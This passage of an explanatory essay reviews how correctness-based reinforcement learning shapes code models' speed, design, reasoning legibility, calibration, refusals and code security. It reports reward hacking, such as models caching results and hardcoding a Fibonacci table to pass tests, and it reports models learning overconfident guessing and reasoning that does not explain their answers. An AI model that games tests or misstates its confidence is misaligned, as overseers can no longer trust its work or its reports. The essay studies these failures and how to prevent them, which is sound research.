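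Adding a score for correctness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, a well-formatted program that passes no tests but has no flaws earns 0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality, a total of 0.70. A program that passes every test but has one medium-severity flaw has a quality score of 1 / 3.5, so it earns 0.2 for format, 0.3 for correctness and 0.14 for quality, a total of 0.64. Qwen and Llama didn't learn to sacrifice correctness for quality in this way. OLMo's lower pass rate is consistent with its having started to do so, but Robeyns and Aitchison don't report whether its programs became emptier.

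The usual remedy is a gate, which lets quality count only once the program is correct:

R = 0 if the program fails a test, and 1 + w·q if it passes them all,

where q is a quality score between 0 and 1 and w is its weight. The useless program now earns nothing, and the correct program with one flaw earns more than 1. Masud and colleagues recommend this approach for preference scores in code generation. Their example is Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only if the resulting code works.

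A gate guarantees that no failing program outscores a passing one, but the model's pass rate can still fall. Suppose that w is 1 and the model can choose between two methods. A plain one passes 60 per cent of the time and has a quality score of 0, while an elegant one passes 40 per cent of the time and has a quality score of 1. The average reward is 0.6 for the plain method and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the elegant one, so training favours the elegant method and the pass rate falls by a third. The plain method has the higher average reward only if w is below 0.5, and a smaller w also weakens the incentive to improve quality.

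A model can also pass a gate with tricks that the tests don't catch. Feng and colleagues found two that improved measured speed without improving the algorithm. Their software ran each program several times and averaged the results, so the model added a cache that remembered the answer from the first run. For a problem about Fibonacci numbers, the model wrote out a table of the first 31 answers, which covered every test but would fail on the next number. Running each trial in a fresh process would stop the cache from working, and testing larger inputs would make the table fail.

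Kadam found a similar weakness in his own experiments with an analyser feedback loop, in which a model revises its code to reduce the number of issues an analyser reports. The loop used public tests to screen revisions, but it still lowered the share of HumanEval+ problems solved under hidden tests by up to 9.9 percentage points. That result may not apply widely, because models have probably seen HumanEval+ in training, and Kadam found no clear loss on contests held after the models' training data ended.

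A gate also doesn't stop the model from gaming the quality score with working code. Kadam compared the feedback loop and fine-tuning with best-of-n sampling, which draws several programs and keeps the one that a scoring rule ranks highest. The loop and fine-tuning did better only on the flaws that their own analysers count. A separate language model used as a judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested.

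### What developers say about their rewards

Meta's researchers and Alibaba's Qwen team, who wrote the two-stage study, have published detailed experiments with speed rewards. These research projects don't show which rewards were used to train commercial models.

Cognition says it used rubrics to train its coding model SWE-1.5. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a grader applies to each answer, much like the maintainers' checks in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. Rubrics can cover flaws that no analyser detects, such as a business rule that appears in nine files. But if the grader is a language model, the model being trained may learn to exploit it. DeepSeek kept learned judges out of coding tasks for this reason. Outsiders also can't tell how much weight rubrics had or what they improved just from knowing that a developer used them.

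Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has complained that training makes models guard too heavily against exceptions, which are errors that stop a program unless its code catches them. A reward based on passing tests could easily have this effect. A program that crashes fails the test, while one that catches the error and returns a default value may pass. The reward also doesn't penalise unnecessary error handling. In real use, hiding an error can be worse than crashing. If a billing program can't find a price and charges zero, the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

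This complaint fits Robeyns and Aitchison's example, in which the model trained without the quality term wrote a handler for an impossible error. Their analysers penalise code that catches errors too broadly. But this one example can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because the starting model may already have written such handlers.

Current models also provide weak evidence about what developers reward. Kadam found that, across thirteen models, the stronger ones write cleaner and safer code by default, but not faster code. This could be because laboratories reward style and security more than speed, but cleaner training data could produce the same pattern.

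### Does the neglect just move to another quality?

Speed training at Meta had a side effect on design, as the models began to leave out class wrappers, method calls and other parts of a program's interface. These parts take time to run but let other code use the program. The speed reward had no term for them, and programs could pass the tests without them. The researchers had to test the models on LiveCodeBench in a format that didn't need class wrappers.

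Another possible cause for the Qwen models is that their fine-tuning data had no general instruction-following examples. Such examples might have taught the models to keep the structure a user asks for. The researchers suggest restoring these examples or requiring programs to preserve the interface.

The budget model shows how rewarding one quality could make a code model sacrifice another that it had previously only neglected. Let x be correctness, y speed and z design, with a budget of 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 28, and suppose that a program passes its tests if x is at least 3.5. A model can pass with y and z both at 3, and changing either would not increase a pass/fail reward. If a reward for speed with no upper limit is added, the model cuts design from 3 to 0 to raise speed modestly, from 3 to 3.97. If the reward stopped increasing at a speed of 3.1, the model could reach that speed and keep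 design at 3. The thresholds in Meta's best rewards therefore have an advantage besides their resistance to noise, because they remove the incentive to increase speed beyond a certain point.

Adding a term to the reward can improve performance on what was already rewarded. In economists' multitask model, paying for one task increases effort on another if the two are complements, meaning that work on one helps with the other. Qwen passed more tests when Robeyns and Aitchison also rewarded code quality, which suggests that quality and correctness may be complements for some models.

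Nobody has checked how most published methods affect qualities other than the one they were meant to improve. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any other quality. Robeyns and Aitchison, for instance, didn't report whether their tidier programs ran faster or slower.

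## Do other properties left out of the reward change in the same way?

A correctness reward also leaves out properties unrelated to speed or design, four of which can be compared with them: whether people can follow a model's reasoning, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether its code is secure. Researchers have measured the first three before and after RLVR, which they have rarely done for speed or design. Most of the training in those studies used mathematics or factual questions rather than code.

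### Reasoning that switches languages

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded only correct answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

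*DeepSeek-R1* describes an extra reward for R1 equal to the share of words in its reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added this to the rest of the reward, so if a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language earns as much as a correct one reasoned entirely in another language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined steadily without the extra reward and stayed stable with it. The model with the extra reward did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at coding.

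In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They gave mathematics problems in English to copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved at successive stages of GRPO training.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
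| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Responses that mixed languages scored higher at the start, so the covariance formula predicts that mixing will spread. Weighting the first set of responses by their scores would raise the mixed share from 25 to 34 per cent, and repeated updates could raise it much further. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, but the percentages all fit samples of 64 responses. If so, only nine responses at that step were in a single language. A response also counts as mixed after one switch, so longer reasoning alone could raise the share.

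To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues stopped another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, from writing any English when the problem was in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Preventing a finished model from mixing languages may also reduce accuracy more than training it not to mix them, so 5.6 points is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by keeping to one language.

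Comparisons between released models are less consistent. On Chinese problems, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its responses, compared with 8.8 per cent for a related model without RLVR. But R1 mixed languages more often than R1-Zero, in 27.1 per cent of responses compared with 10.9 per cent, which is the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. Li and colleagues think this discrepancy may be due to their method of always choosing the most likely next token.

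### Reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

Reasoning written in a single language can still be useless to a reader. Researchers also define legibility inconsistently, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Some ask people whether they can follow the text, some ask an AI judge, and some test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning to catch bad answers.

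Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a definition of sufficient reasoning that software can check. They delete the answer from the reasoning and ask a second model to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match. They also measure how much the trained model's own answer depends on its reasoning, by cutting the reasoning short at each token and checking whether that answer becomes less likely.

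A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 40 tasks. After RLVR, sufficiency had fallen on 17 of them, and on 19 the answer depended less on the reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The model often didn't need the reasoning. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a copy trained to answer without reasoning was about as accurate or better. In a matrix rearrangement task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out the equations of the lines and calculated where they met, and both measures rose. So rewarding correctness seems to encourage clear reasoning when the model has to write out its calculations, but does little to encourage it otherwise.

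The starting policy also mattered, as tasks with sufficient reasoning before training tended to have it afterwards too (a correlation of 0.62). When Yu and colleagues added rewards for both measures, both improved without lowering accuracy, which suggests neglect rather than a trade-off with accuracy.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gets a similar result without scoring the text. During training, a weaker model with fixed weights takes over parts of the stronger model's response, so the stronger model gets more reward if the weaker one can continue from its reasoning. The stronger model's choice of words stayed closer to the weaker model's than it did under ordinary GRPO.

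A similar mismatch appears with images. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes a model that reasons about which object a person needs and then draws a box around it. The reward depended only on the box. After 500 training steps, the share of cases in which the model drew a correct box but named the wrong object rose from 4.01 to 4.98 per cent. The change is small, but with 10,000 test cases it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

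### Does readable reasoning have to cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a model's language changes in the same way. They define language drift as the KL divergence from a distribution of human reasoning and answers to the model's distribution. They prove that a reward for answers alone sets no upper limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. The proof counts any sequence of models whose average reward never falls as a training run, so it shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but not that GRPO will produce it.

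They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure covers answers as well as reasoning, and answers alone can produce this result. Suppose people get a problem right 90 per cent of the time. A model copies their reasoning exactly but makes a mistake only once in a thousand attempts. Its drift is

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.999) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.37.

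With one mistake in a million, the drift is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as the mistake rate approaches zero, even though the wording of the reasoning hasn't changed.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers can account for all the divergence, but argue that if the same reasoning now leads to a different answer, its meaning has drifted. This is convincing for problems that people can't solve, where human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, but much less so when the model is just making fewer slips. The results of Yu and colleagues also suggest that, at least on their tasks, clearer reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

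### Why a pass/fail reward favours confident guesses

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. A pass/fail reward discourages a model from saying "I don't know" when it is unsure, because that response earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a one-in-eight chance of being right earns 0.125 on average. If one response in a GRPO group guesses correctly and the others admit ignorance, training makes guessing more likely and admitting ignorance less likely. The reward doesn't change if the model answers and adds that it is only 12 per cent sure, so honest statements of confidence are neither penalised nor encouraged.

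Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it without a KL penalty on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. To calculate their main measure, expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also tested the model on six datasets it wasn't trained on.

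| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail with a calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Pass/fail training made calibration better on HotpotQA and worse elsewhere, but the model's behaviour seems to have changed in the same way in both cases. After training, its calibration error equalled its share of wrong answers, which was 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent elsewhere. A model that gave 100 per cent confidence to every answer would get exactly these figures. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93 per cent on both sets of questions, if it was overconfident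 throughout. Training apparently raised that to about 100 per cent on both. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by much more than confidence, and widened elsewhere because accuracy barely changed.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

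R = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average reward has derivative 2(p − q) with respect to q, the model's stated probability of being right, so it is highest when q equals p, the true probability. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if the model claims certainty, 0 if it claims 0 per cent, and 0.09 if it claims 30 per cent.

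A model that states its confidence honestly receives an average reward of p², which rises with p, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right receives 0.36 on average. Some other scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence receives an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives 0.

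The calibration term almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. Prompting reduced the error far less. When Damani and colleagues told the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### Does training on mathematics weaken refusals?

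Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning often weakens that habit. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that RLVR preserves it. They compared six trained models with their starting models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, using a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. The share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, whereas it rose by 24.8 points for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

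The average conceals different results for different starting models. The table shows the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | RLVR task | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (first run) | Mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (second run) | Mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
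| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started from the mathematics model. In the other four runs, the share of harmful replies across all five collections rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Most of the individual increases could be due to chance, but the rise from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, in the model that had been the safest, is too large for that. The model trained on code barely changed.

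The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not a clean test of the method either, because the two fine-tuned models learned from different data. All three models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned models gave harmful replies to 27.5 and 50.3 per cent of the 1,000 prompts, and the RLVR model to 15.7 per cent. Cho and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning did erode safety.

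Their theory is close to the earlier covariance formula, with exp(success rate / β) in place of the reward, so safety stays the same if it is unrelated to success. This fits the training task, since the mathematics problems did not ask for help with crimes. But the formula compares different replies to the same prompt, and a harmful request has no correct answer to reward. Any change in refusals must therefore come from changes to the weights that both kinds of task share, and the formula does not cover that effect.

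Cho and colleagues also derive a limit for the case where safety and success are related, but it is often too loose to be useful. If training keeps only successful replies and the starting success rate is a, the share of safe replies can change by at most √(1/a − 1). At a starting success rate of 40 per cent this limit is 1.22, but no share can change by more than 1. The limit is therefore informative only when the starting success rate is above 50 per cent.

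### Security has a gap but no before-and-after test

An insecure program can pass every ordinary test. If a website inserts whatever visitors type into a database command, it will work correctly when someone enters the name Maria, but an attacker can type a command of their own and retrieve the customer list.

BaxBench tests whether a web application's server side works and then attacks it. According to Kadam, the attacks succeeded on about half of the working programs. SusVibes gives agents tasks in real repositories, and most of their working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. In his own run of SusVibes with current models, Kadam found working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks.

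These figures measure the gap between working code and secure code in finished models. They don't show whether RLVR widened it, because neither benchmark compares a model with its own starting policy. The problem is older than RLVR. Kadam cites a study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in which about 40 per cent of 1,689 programs written for high-risk situations were vulnerable. Another study gave Copilot situations in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. Imitation alone could therefore produce much of the gap.

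The hints in SusVibes make security part of the request, so agents that still write insecure code either can't find the flaw or have learned to give it little weight. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. More capable models also tend to write more secure code, so if correctness training does harm security, other parts of model development appear to make up for it.

### Why the properties fared differently

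| Property | Change after correctness training | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in one language | Declined in controlled runs | Mixed responses scored higher |
| Sufficient reasoning | Fell on 17 of 40 tasks | No pressure where the model could answer without reasoning |
| Admitting ignorance | Not measured directly | Competes with guessing |
| Stated confidence | Rose to near certainty | No direct pressure, so probably a side effect |
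| Refusals | Mostly held, with one clear decline | No pressure, but shared weights |
| Secure code | Unknown | Probably no pressure unless a test attacks the program |

The model mostly kept its refusals because it was trained on mathematics and coding problems, which gave it little practice at responding differently to the kind of prompt it refuses. Its reasoning was more exposed to change, because reasoning is part of every response that training reinforces. Any habit of reasoning that happened to accompany correct answers could become more common, whether or not it made the text easier to read.

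Like reasoning, speed and design are exposed to optimisation pressure, because every rewarded program has a running time and a structure. The evidence about refusals is therefore a poor guide to how speed and design will change. A model might keep refusing harmful requests throughout a long run of training on coding contests while its programs became steadily more tangled.
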